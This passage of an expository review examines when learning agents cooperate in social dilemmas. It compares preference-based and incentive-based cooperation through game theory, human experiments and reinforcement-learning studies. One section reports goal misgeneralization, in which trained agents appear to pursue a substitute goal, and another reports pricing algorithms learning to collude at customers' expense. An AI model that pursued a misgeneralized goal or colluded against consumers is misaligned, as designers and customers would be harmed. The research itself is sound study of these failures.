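# Robustness of cooperation among learning agents: preferences compared with repeated-game incentives

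## Two ways to sustain cooperation, and what it means for cooperation to be robust

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour from experience. When several such agents share an environment, as pricing algorithms do in a market, each may gain by acting at the others' expense, although all would do better if none did. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. Agents can cooperate in one for two different reasons. An agent may cooperate because its objective gives weight to what happens to its partner or to the act of cooperating. An agent whose objective counts only its own payoff may also cooperate, because if it defected today, its partner would stop cooperating tomorrow. These two kinds of cooperation depend on different conditions, so they can fail at different times, even though an observer may see no difference between them while conditions stay the same.

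### The prisoner's dilemma and two relatives

In the prisoner's dilemma two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The standard matrix has these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 (R, mutual cooperation) | 0, 5 (S, cooperating with a defector) |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 (T, defecting on a cooperator) | 1, 1 (P, mutual defection) |

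Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a self-interested agent defects whatever it expects its partner to do. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing alone. It earns each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would earn each 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn the agents less than mutual cooperation, because 2R > T + S (6 against 5).

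*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is present when T exceeds R and fear is present when P exceeds S, so the prisoner's dilemma has both.

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with simpler algebra. A cooperator gives up c to give the partner b, with b > c > 0, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Greed and fear both equal c, so cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. In the standard matrix, it lowers the payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

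In the stag hunt, an agent may defect from fear but not from greed. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each agent's payoff is 5 if both cooperate, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets only 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and an agent does better to cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 25% likely to do so. Leibo and colleagues count the stag hunt as a social dilemma because their definition requires only fear or greed. On the stricter usage, in which each agent gains by defecting, it is a related problem of trust.

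| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, standard matrix | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

### From single moves to learned policies

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action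 it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep Q-networks compute these estimates with a neural network instead of storing them in a table.

The discount factor δ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) ended each training game with probability 0.1 after every round, so games lasted ten rounds on average. This is equivalent to an endless game with δ = 0.9, where unbroken mutual cooperation in the standard matrix is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each agent.

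Suppose the game is repeated and each agent chooses once, at the start, between always defecting and grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until any defection and defecting forever after. At δ = 0.9, two grim-trigger agents earn 30 each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. A constant defector who meets grim trigger earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14, while its partner earns 9. These payoffs form a stag hunt, so repetition has added a cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The folk theorems of game theory establish far more generally that repetition can add cooperative equilibria.

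Much of the research on learning agents uses independent learners, each of which treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing as the others learn, and standard single-agent methods do not account for this. Baker, summarising earlier experiments, notes that a reinforcement learner learns to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat partner, which copies its opponent's last move. But learners facing each other often end up in mutual defection, even when better equilibria exist.

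A matrix also leaves out what agents must do to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues argue that in real dilemmas cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy and often a matter of degree. They define a sequential social dilemma as a simulated world, played over many steps, in which some cooperative and defecting policies have long-run payoffs that satisfy the inequalities of a matrix-game dilemma. To check whether a world qualifies, they sort trained policies into cooperators and defectors by a measure of behaviour such as aggressiveness, play the policies against one another, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two matrix.

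In Gathering, one of the two worlds Leibo and colleagues studied, two agents collect apples that regrow after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting earns no reward. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removals long, and less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, the other world, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Both worlds can yield a prisoner's dilemma matrix, yet a larger neural network made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering it is defecting, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack it is cooperating, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. So if cooperation falls after some change, the incentives may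 be no worse, and cooperating may have become harder to do.

They also found that agents who discounted the future less defected more readily in both worlds. Under grim trigger, by contrast, patience makes cooperation more worthwhile. The results probably differ because defection under grim trigger leads to later punishment, whereas in Gathering it can lead to later gains. Removing a rival takes time now but leaves the apples uncontested later, so a patient agent has more reason to defect.

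### A counterfactual that separates the mechanisms

The two mechanisms can be distinguished by whether an agent would still cooperate if nobody could respond to its action. If an agent cooperates in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when both agents know it is final, its cooperation is preference-based. If it cooperated in earlier rounds but defects in the final one, its earlier cooperation was incentive-based, because it was cooperating for the sake of future rounds.

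"Nobody" has to include third parties. *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) gives the hypothetical example of Paul, a dismissed executive who sabotages his former company's files. If Paul is playing a repeated game, he must expect the sabotage to bring him some later benefit, perhaps from future employers. He then needs people to learn that he did it, and he has less reason to do it if he is older. If he is repaying an insult, he gains nothing from publicity, and his age should make no difference. For artificial agents, the equivalent of future employers is any later partner who can read a record of their conduct.

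The agent must also give up some of its own payoff by cooperating, or the test is uninformative. When apples in Gathering were abundant enough, even patient agents never learned to attack, because apples grew faster than an agent could collect them. Such agents would pass the test without giving any weight to the rival's payoff.

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, wrote the competing explanations down as rules for a single game. In each period chance draws a payoff for each of two players. The sum is positive, but one of the two may face a loss. If both approve, they receive those payoffs, and if either refuses, both get zero. Cooperating means approving a loss to oneself, and the rules differ in when a player does so:

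- An altruist with weight α on the partner's payoff approves when w₁ + αw₂ > 0, where w₁ is its own payoff and w₂ the partner's. With α = 0.5 it accepts a loss of 20 if the partner gains more than 40.
- A self-interested, forward-looking player accepts losses up to a limit ℓ. The limit rises with δ and equals zero when δ is zero.

Under the second rule, the player refuses every loss when there is no future play. The altruist's rule does not contain δ, so the losses the altruist accepts do not depend on future play.

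Cabral and colleagues describe another motive, a taste for returning kindness, which Sobel calls intrinsic reciprocity. They score a partner's kindness from its past decisions about its own losses, on a scale where 100 is the largest possible loss. Accepting a loss of 60 adds 0.6 to the score, and refusing it subtracts 0.4. The higher the score, the more weight the player puts on the partner's payoff. Such a player cooperates in a known final round after good treatment but may refuse after bad treatment, so the answer to the counterfactual depends on the history. The motive falls between the two mechanisms. It is a preference, because it doesn't depend on future rounds, but a hostile partner can suppress it. It also gives a self-interested partner a reason to behave well while rounds remain.

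In the experiment, Cabral and colleagues classed 74.2 per cent of their 132 subjects as strictly selfish, 19.2 per cent as having some altruistic or other-regarding concern and 3.7 per cent as responding to kindness. In two of the four treatments they put the counterfactual into practice by telling subjects when the last period had come. The published version, *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), kept the broad conclusion but added that past kindness affects behaviour in a subtler way. The shares come from one game in one laboratory, so they don't establish how common each motive is among people in general. Sobel cautions more generally that an explanation of any of these kinds can usually be made to fit a single observation, and that only specific versions of each make predictions that data can reject.

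### What "preference" means for a trained network

A trained network's "preference" can mean either the reward its designers wrote for training, which they know exactly, or the disposition the finished policy shows. The two often agree but are not guaranteed to, because the reward shapes the policy only during training. Once training stops, the policy is a function from observations to actions.

Training on a purely selfish reward can produce a policy that cooperates even when nobody can respond. For example, a network that has learned tit-for-tat and cannot observe how many rounds remain will cooperate with a cooperative partner in the last round as in any other. It passes the counterfactual test, even though incentives produced its behaviour. People also keep following rules that no longer benefit them. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens designed repeated games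 in which returning cooperation only while further interaction remained was a mistake for any payoff-maximising player, whatever that player believed. It was still one of the cooperative strategies that subjects used most.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, with a reward that counts others' outcomes producing reciprocators rather than unconditional altruists. Baker trained agents whose rewards included a random share of each other's payoffs. He redrew the shares for every game and gave each agent only a noisy reading of them. He then tested the agents with purely selfish payoffs, and gave them that information, in a game with the payoffs of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. Agents trained on selfish rewards alone defected. Those trained with shared rewards largely cooperated with one another, but they defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator.

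A related failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to an agent that earns low reward after some aspect of its environment changes, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be able to do what its designers intended. In one of their examples, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them and had never earned reward for following as such. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one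 edge of the map. They class that as a failure of capability because the agent no longer pursued anything coherent.

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the danger is greatest when almost no training situation separates the intended goal from its substitute but almost every later situation does. Cooperating agents can easily end up in this position. If every training partner punishes defection, a policy that serves the partner and one that merely avoids punishment may earn much the same reward, so training has little basis for choosing between them. Shah and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. Training reward is evidence about an agent's disposition but cannot settle it, so the trained policy has to be tested in situations where defection goes unpunished.

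### Robust to which change, and for which agents

Here, cooperation is robust if it survives a specified change. The payoffs may change, as when the temptation T rises, or the horizon may change, as when δ falls or the agents learn which round is the last. The agents may meet new partners, including ones that defect. The surroundings, such as the layout of a simulated world, may also differ from those of training while the payoffs stay the same. Any of these changes can produce distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later.

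Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, make this precise by defining a context as everything that stays fixed during one game but may differ between games. They train a policy in one context and measure its performance in another, using an index that equals 0 when average profit is at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 when it is at the joint maximum. In the standard matrix, the same index would be (average payoff − 1)/2. A high score is not the right aim with every partner. Du and colleagues ask that an agent cooperate with like-minded strangers and also resist those who try to exploit it, and an agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector does not meet the second condition.

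It also matters whether the agents are frozen, with parameters that no longer change, or still learning, because the same change can push the two in opposite directions. Suppose two grim-trigger agents play the standard matrix at δ = 0.9, and each intended cooperation comes out as a defection 1 per cent of the time. One slip ends cooperation for the rest of the game, and over many games the agents manage mutual cooperation in about 83 per cent of rounds. If δ falls to 0.2, frozen agents cooperate more, in about 98 per cent of rounds, because most games end before anyone slips. But ignoring the rare slips, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is now worth 3/0.8 = 3.75, while defecting is worth 5 + 0.2/0.8 = 5.25, so agents that keep learning from their own payoffs have good reason to drift towards defection.

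Frozen agents can fare worse than agents that keep learning when their partners change. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms to set prices in a simulated market, where cooperation between sellers means collusion at the customers' expense. In training, the pairs reached index values between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then matched each algorithm with one trained in an identical market from a different random seed. Frozen policies fell to roughly the one-shot equilibrium and stayed there however long they played. When the algorithms kept updating, collusion also broke down at first, but it slowly returned to a relatively high level. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and the researchers doubt that relearning on that scale is feasible in a real market.

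## Calculating when repeated interaction makes cooperation pay

A self-interested agent cooperates when the future cooperation it would lose by defecting is worth more than the immediate gain. The comparison depends on the four payoffs, the continuation probability δ and the partner's response to a defection. The calculation is easiest when the partner plays grim trigger, which punishes a defector as heavily as the prisoner's dilemma allows.

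### The grim-trigger threshold

An agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner earns R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now earns T once. Both agents then defect forever, so it earns P in each later round and its total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

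δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the standard matrix, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, which corresponds to games that last two rounds on average. In the donation game, it is c/b, or one third when b = 3 and c = 1. The payoff S does not appear in either formula because an agent that is certain of its partner's strategy never expects to cooperate with a defector.

The threat of permanent defection is credible because, once either agent has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, and defecting is the best reply to that. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither agent could gain by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. Two grim-trigger agents are in such an equilibrium whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

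If an agent discounts future rewards and the game may also end, the relevant δ is the product of the discount factor and the continuation probability. This δ applies per round, and in a sequential social dilemma a round can last many steps because a partner needs time to notice a defection and respond. If that takes 100 steps and the agent discounts by 0.99 per step, the effective δ is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That is too low to sustain cooperation in the standard matrix, even though the per-step discount factor is close to 1.

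### What the folk theorems prove

James Friedman's 1971 theorem generalises the grim-trigger argument. If an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game does, and the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces that outcome. This works because the players can threaten to return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language-model agents, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state a theorem of the same form for repetition and for three other arrangements, including binding contracts.

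*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) allows harsher punishments. Its benchmark is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than this benchmark. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which lets the group punish one member without punishing everyone alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark is P, which is also the one-shot equilibrium payoff, so the two theorems cover the same outcomes.

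Both theorems assume that players know the payoffs, observe past moves and never reach a round they know to be the last. Under these conditions, a wide range of outcomes is possible for patient players. In the standard matrix, if one agent cooperates in every round and the other defects in every third round, the first averages 2 and the second about 3.67. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so patient agents can sustain this unequal arrangement too.

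Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ, because cooperating with a constant defector never raises a player's payoff. Reaching the grim-trigger threshold therefore makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, and the theorems do not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error will learn to cooperate.

### How a known last round removes the incentive

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* analyzes a prisoner's dilemma with 20 rounds. In round 20 there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect. In round 19 they know that both will defect in round 20 whatever they do now, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. The chapter adds that every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round, so even threats that a player would not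 want to carry out cannot sustain cooperation.

A random ending blocks this argument because another round may always follow, but a cap on the number of rounds restores it. If a simulated game ends with probability 0.1 after each round but never runs beyond round 100, an agent that counts rounds could in principle reason backwards from round 100. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that a long game with a known end can sustain cooperation if players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. The small chance that a player is committed to cooperating then lets players build a reputation for cooperating.

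People respond to whether a game's ending is known or random, though less neatly than the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared the two in games of the same expected length and found more cooperation when the ending was random. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed this and later experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and report that cooperation collapses towards zero in the last round of fixed-length games, with no similar fall in randomly ending games. But in one comparison using public goods games, contributions were no higher under random endings, though they dropped less between the first round and the last.

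### Allowing for doubt about the partner

The grim-trigger threshold assumes that the agent knows its partner will cooperate. Suppose instead that each agent chooses between grim trigger and constant defection, as in the earlier example at δ = 0.9. For any δ, the agent's discounted totals are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
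| **Agent always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

If the agent thinks the two kinds of partner equally likely, grim trigger is at least as good when the top row adds up to at least as much as the bottom row. This simplifies to

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when this condition holds strictly. The threshold is 0.6 in the standard matrix and 2c/(b + c) in the donation game, or 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. This threshold does depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The lower S is, the more future cooperation the agent needs to justify the risk.

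The even split is only a convention, and the same table shows exactly how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for an agent to do better by playing it too. In the standard matrix at δ = 0.9, grim trigger earns 16 more than constant defection against a grim-trigger partner and 1 less against a defector, so it is the better choice if the partner is more than 1/17, or about 6 per cent, likely to play grim trigger. The required probability rises as δ falls, to 20 per cent at δ = 0.75, 50 per cent at δ = 0.6 and 100 per cent at δ = 0.5.

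Dal Bó and Fréchette call this probability the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, a term from the study of adapting populations. If agents gradually switch to whichever of the two strategies earns more, the population moves towards cooperation when its share of grim-trigger players is above this probability, and towards defection when the share is below it.

### How well the thresholds predict behaviour

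In its March 2016 version, Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Subjects played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and the survey concentrates on the first round of each game. This table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in that round:

| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
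| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Both thresholds separate low from high cooperation, and do so better once people have experience. Most of the change comes from people who stop cooperating where the incentives do not support it. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* had already reported this decline in their own laboratory experiments. Experience also strengthens the effect of δ. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth.

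Cooperation differs widely between treatments, which the averages don't show. In one treatment, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs were equivalent to the standard matrix with S lowered from 0 to −15. Cooperation could be an equilibrium because the grim-trigger threshold was still 0.5, but it was not risk-dominant because the risk-dominance threshold was 0.9. Very few people cooperated. According to the survey, when cooperation can be an equilibrium but is not risk-dominant, experienced people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games.

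Risk dominance doesn't guarantee high cooperation either. Cooperation was risk-dominant in all three treatments with δ = 0.875. By the seventh game, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round in one treatment, against 30 and 35 per cent in the other two. In the high-cooperation treatment, cooperating was worthwhile if a player thought its partner at least about 5 per cent likely to play grim trigger, while the other two required about 29 and 35 per cent. A designer who wants dependable cooperation should therefore aim well above the risk-dominance threshold, so that cooperating is worthwhile even for agents with serious doubts about their partners.

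Those doubts change with experience. Subjects whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, even though they usually had a new partner. Games that happened to run long also made later cooperation more likely, with ten extra rounds adding about 6 points. Near the boundary, then, early chance events can lead groups with identical incentives to different outcomes.

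The survey also describes an experiment suggesting that what drives cooperation changes at the thresholds. Anna Dreber and colleagues had subjects play both repeated games and a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Generosity in the dictator game predicted cooperation in the repeated games only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

Learning algorithms show a broadly similar pattern but cooperate less. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learning algorithms with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, holding T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 fixed while varying R and δ. With the study's baseline settings, people cooperated more in every version, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The algorithms never cooperated when both R and δ were low. At R =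 32, the lowest reward for mutual cooperation, the formulas give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.72 and a risk-dominance threshold of about 0.82.

When Kasberger and colleagues made their algorithms explore more, the algorithms cooperated more than people did when R and δ were both very high. The same payoffs can therefore produce different levels of cooperation depending on how an agent learns, so the thresholds alone cannot predict those levels.

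### Reciprocal strategies when agents make mistakes

All these calculations assume that agents make the moves they intend. Suppose instead that each agent makes the opposite move by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and both agents see the actual moves. The chance that neither makes a mistake in a given round is 0.95², or about 90 per cent, so two grim-trigger agents have only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 20 rounds without triggering permanent defection. Mistakes also weaken the incentive to cooperate, because some future cooperation will be lost anyway. At this error rate, the grim-trigger threshold in the standard matrix rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

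Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. Much of the interest in it comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe the first as a fixed-length contest among 14 game theorists. The second had 62 entries and a continuation probability of 0.99654, so games lasted about 289 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat won both. However, a strategy's tournament score depends on the other entries, and a strategy that does well against a varied field may do badly against a copy of itself.

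Tit-for-tat has this problem when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, its partner copies the defection in the next round while the first agent returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 instead of 3, until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or start mutual defection. Over a long game all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the mistakes are, so each agent's average falls to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

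Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. In the standard matrix, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner can cooperate and earn 3 in every round, or defect and start an alternation that earns it 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Cooperating is at least as good if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. An agent that has just suffered a defection faces the same two payoff streams, because it can forgive and restore cooperation or retaliate and start the alternation. Retaliating is at least as good only if δ ≤ 2/3. Both conditions hold at δ = 2/3, but tit-for-tat still fails there after mutual defection. It prescribes defecting forever, which is worth 3, while cooperating once would start the alternation 0, 5, 0, 5, which is worth 6. Two tit-for-tat agents are therefore not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ in the standard matrix.

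Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly. After one agent slips, the two moves differ, so both agents defect in the next round. Their moves then match, and both return to cooperation. But this brief punishment may not deter a deliberate defector, who earns T and then P where cooperating would have earned R twice. Cooperation pays only if T + δP ≤ R + δR, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

If players punish a defection with one round of mutual defection and then return to cooperation, the standard matrix requires a continuation probability of δ ≥ 1, which is impossible if the game has any chance of ending. The defector earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, but gets the larger payoff first, before the game can end. In the donation game the threshold is c/(b − c), or 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1.

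A second round of punishment solves the problem. Both agents defect for exactly two rounds after any defection, then cooperate again. In the standard matrix, neither agent gains by defecting if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.62. The table compares the four strategies, each paired with a copy of itself. The thresholds are calculated without mistakes, and the last column gives the average payoff per round in a long game with 5 per cent mistakes.

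| Strategy | Lowest δ, standard matrix | After one slip | Average payoff with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | Permanent defection | 1.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | Alternating defection | 2.25 |
| Two-round punishment | 0.62 | Cooperation after two rounds of defection | 2.65 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | None below 1 | Cooperation after one round of defection | 2.78 |

Shorter punishments waste less after an accident but deter less, so an agent must be more patient for them to keep it cooperating. Tit-for-tat does worse than the two-round punishment in both columns, but it is one of the strategies people use most. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most subjects' strategies in 15 of 17 treatments, while win-stay lose-shift is always rare.

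The algorithms that Kasberger and colleagues trained in fixed pairs often learned win-stay lose-shift and almost never learned grim trigger. Some learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, so pairs of them alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the researchers rematched algorithms within larger groups, that strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. The way agents are matched during training can therefore affect how well their cooperation withstands mistakes.

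### When agents cannot see each other's moves

An agent often observes only a consequence of its partner's action, such as low joint output, which could also result from bad luck. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. Suppose two agents play the standard matrix but see only a shared signal, which is bad 10 per cent of the time if both cooperate and 60 per cent if one defects. They cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

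Defecting still gains an agent 2 immediately, but it now raises the chance of punishment by only 50 percentage points. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 when agents see each other's moves. Punishment can also start when nobody has defected, so at δ = 0.9 each agent's discounted average payoff is about 2.05 per round, well below the 3 from unbroken cooperation.

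The loss is large partly because the agents cannot tell from the signal who defected, so they can only punish both. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when very patient players can avoid such losses. Its main condition is that, for any two players, there are situations in which a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of public signals as a deviation by the other. Players can then shift future payoffs from the likelier offender to the other player, which wastes less. Under this condition, the folk theorem still applies even though players do not observe each other's moves directly. A designer of a group of agents may therefore do more for cooperation by keeping a log that helps identify the defector than by penalizing everyone more harshly.

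### Small uncertainty about payoffs

An agent may also be slightly unsure what its partner stands to gain. Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, studied which equilibria survive when each round's payoffs have a small chance of differing from those in the matrix. They call an equilibrium robust if every game close enough to the original game has an equilibrium in which players almost always make the same moves as in the original equilibrium.

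An example in their 2009 version shows how a tiny doubt can undo cooperation. Each round has a randomly drawn whole number from 1 to L. If the number is L, player 1 has an overwhelming temptation to defect. Otherwise, the usual payoffs apply. Player 1 sees the number, while player 2 sees either the number or one less, with equal probability. With L = 1,000, the temptation arises in one round in a thousand.

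Suppose player 2 sees 999. The true number is equally likely to be 999 or 1,000, so there is at least an even chance that player 1 will defect. If cooperation is not risk-dominant, player 2 defects too. Now suppose player 1 sees 999. Player 2 is equally likely to have seen 999 or 998, so player 1 also faces at least an even chance of defection, and defects. The same reasoning applies to 998 and every lower number, so both players defect even in rounds where neither has any unusual temptation.

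Chassang and Takahashi proved that grim trigger survives all sufficiently small doubts of this kind only when δ is above the risk-dominance threshold, which is 0.6 in the standard matrix. Their result gives a theoretical basis for using even odds, which might otherwise look like a convention.

They also found a more robust way to punish. Under grim trigger, an agent that cooperates while its partner defects receives S and then suffers permanent defection along with the offender. Under what they call selective punishment, the offender must cooperate for a time while its victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If both agents deviate at once, both defect forever.

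The next table gives an agent's total discounted payoff in the standard matrix at δ = 0.55, which lies between the two thresholds, when selective punishment lasts two rounds on average.

| This round | Grim trigger | Selective punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 6.22 | 6.39 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 1.22 | 5.18 |
| Both defect | 2.22 | 2.22 |

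Under grim trigger, an agent does better by cooperating only if its partner is likely enough to cooperate. Selective punishment removes this condition because the agent can expect compensation if it is exploited. In the standard matrix, selective punishment is robust for any δ above 0.5, which eliminates almost all of the increase in δ that doubt about the partner would otherwise require.

However, the compensation has to be large enough. Chassang and Takahashi also proved that if no equilibrium has a round in which one player cooperates while the other defects, permanent defection is the only robust equilibrium, even when grim trigger would support cooperation under certainty. The treatment equivalent to S = −15 falls into this class because, at δ = 0.75, no future reward the partner would be willing to provide could make up for a loss that large. This is consistent with the very low cooperation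 that the experimenters observed.

Robustness to payoff uncertainty also requires more informative monitoring. Chassang and Takahashi's folk theorem for imperfect monitoring assumes that the signals can statistically distinguish every combination of moves, including those in which several players deviate together. With two agents and two moves each, that takes at least four signals. Their results concern small uncertainties about payoffs that are mostly independent from round to round or soon become public, so they do not cover an agent that hides a lasting difference in its objective.

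## Training self-interested agents to reciprocate

An agent that learns from its own payoffs will learn to cooperate only if its partner's responses already make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Two agents that don't reciprocate at first give each other no incentive to cooperate. Researchers have tried to solve this by building reciprocity into agents, letting agents anticipate how their partners learn, or rewarding reciprocity directly.

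### Why independent learners usually end up defecting

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied the problem in 1996 with Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying how the agents explored and how they represented their estimates. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues cite that work as consistent with their own finding that independent learners defect.

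A small calculation shows why. Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose the partner cooperates with probability p if the agent cooperated last round and with probability q if it defected. A cooperative move costs the agent 1 now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by p − q. It therefore pays only if

δ(p − q) > c/b.

At δ = 0.9, the gap between p and q must exceed 0.37. An untrained partner moves more or less at random, so p and q are about equal and the agent learns to defect. The partner faces the same situation and also learns to defect, which drives both its p and its q towards zero. Each agent could make the other more cooperative by becoming a reciprocator, but an independent learner ignores this because it treats the partner's current policy as fixed.

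Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested how strong this tendency is. Their agents remembered the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The payoff T for defecting on a cooperator was 1.3, 1.5 or 1.9, and the payoff S for cooperating with a defector was −1.5 times T. Each game began as if both agents had just cooperated, and ended with probability 0.05 after every round. Cooperation still emerged reliably only when T was lowered to 0.5, below the payoff for mutual cooperation, which removed the incentive to defect on a cooperator.

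Weak incentives do not explain the failure to cooperate. δ was 0.95, well above the risk-dominance threshold, which was at most 0.79 across the three dilemmas. An agent choosing between grim trigger and constant defection would have expected a higher payoff from grim trigger even if it thought its partner was only 14 per cent likely to play it too.

### Tit-for-tat built from two trained policies

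Lerer and Peysakhovich's own remedy doesn't rely on agents discovering reciprocity. They train the cooperative and the defecting behaviour separately and write the rule for switching between them by hand:

1. Two agents train together on the sum of their rewards, which produces a cooperative policy. Two others train on their own rewards alone, which produces a selfish policy.
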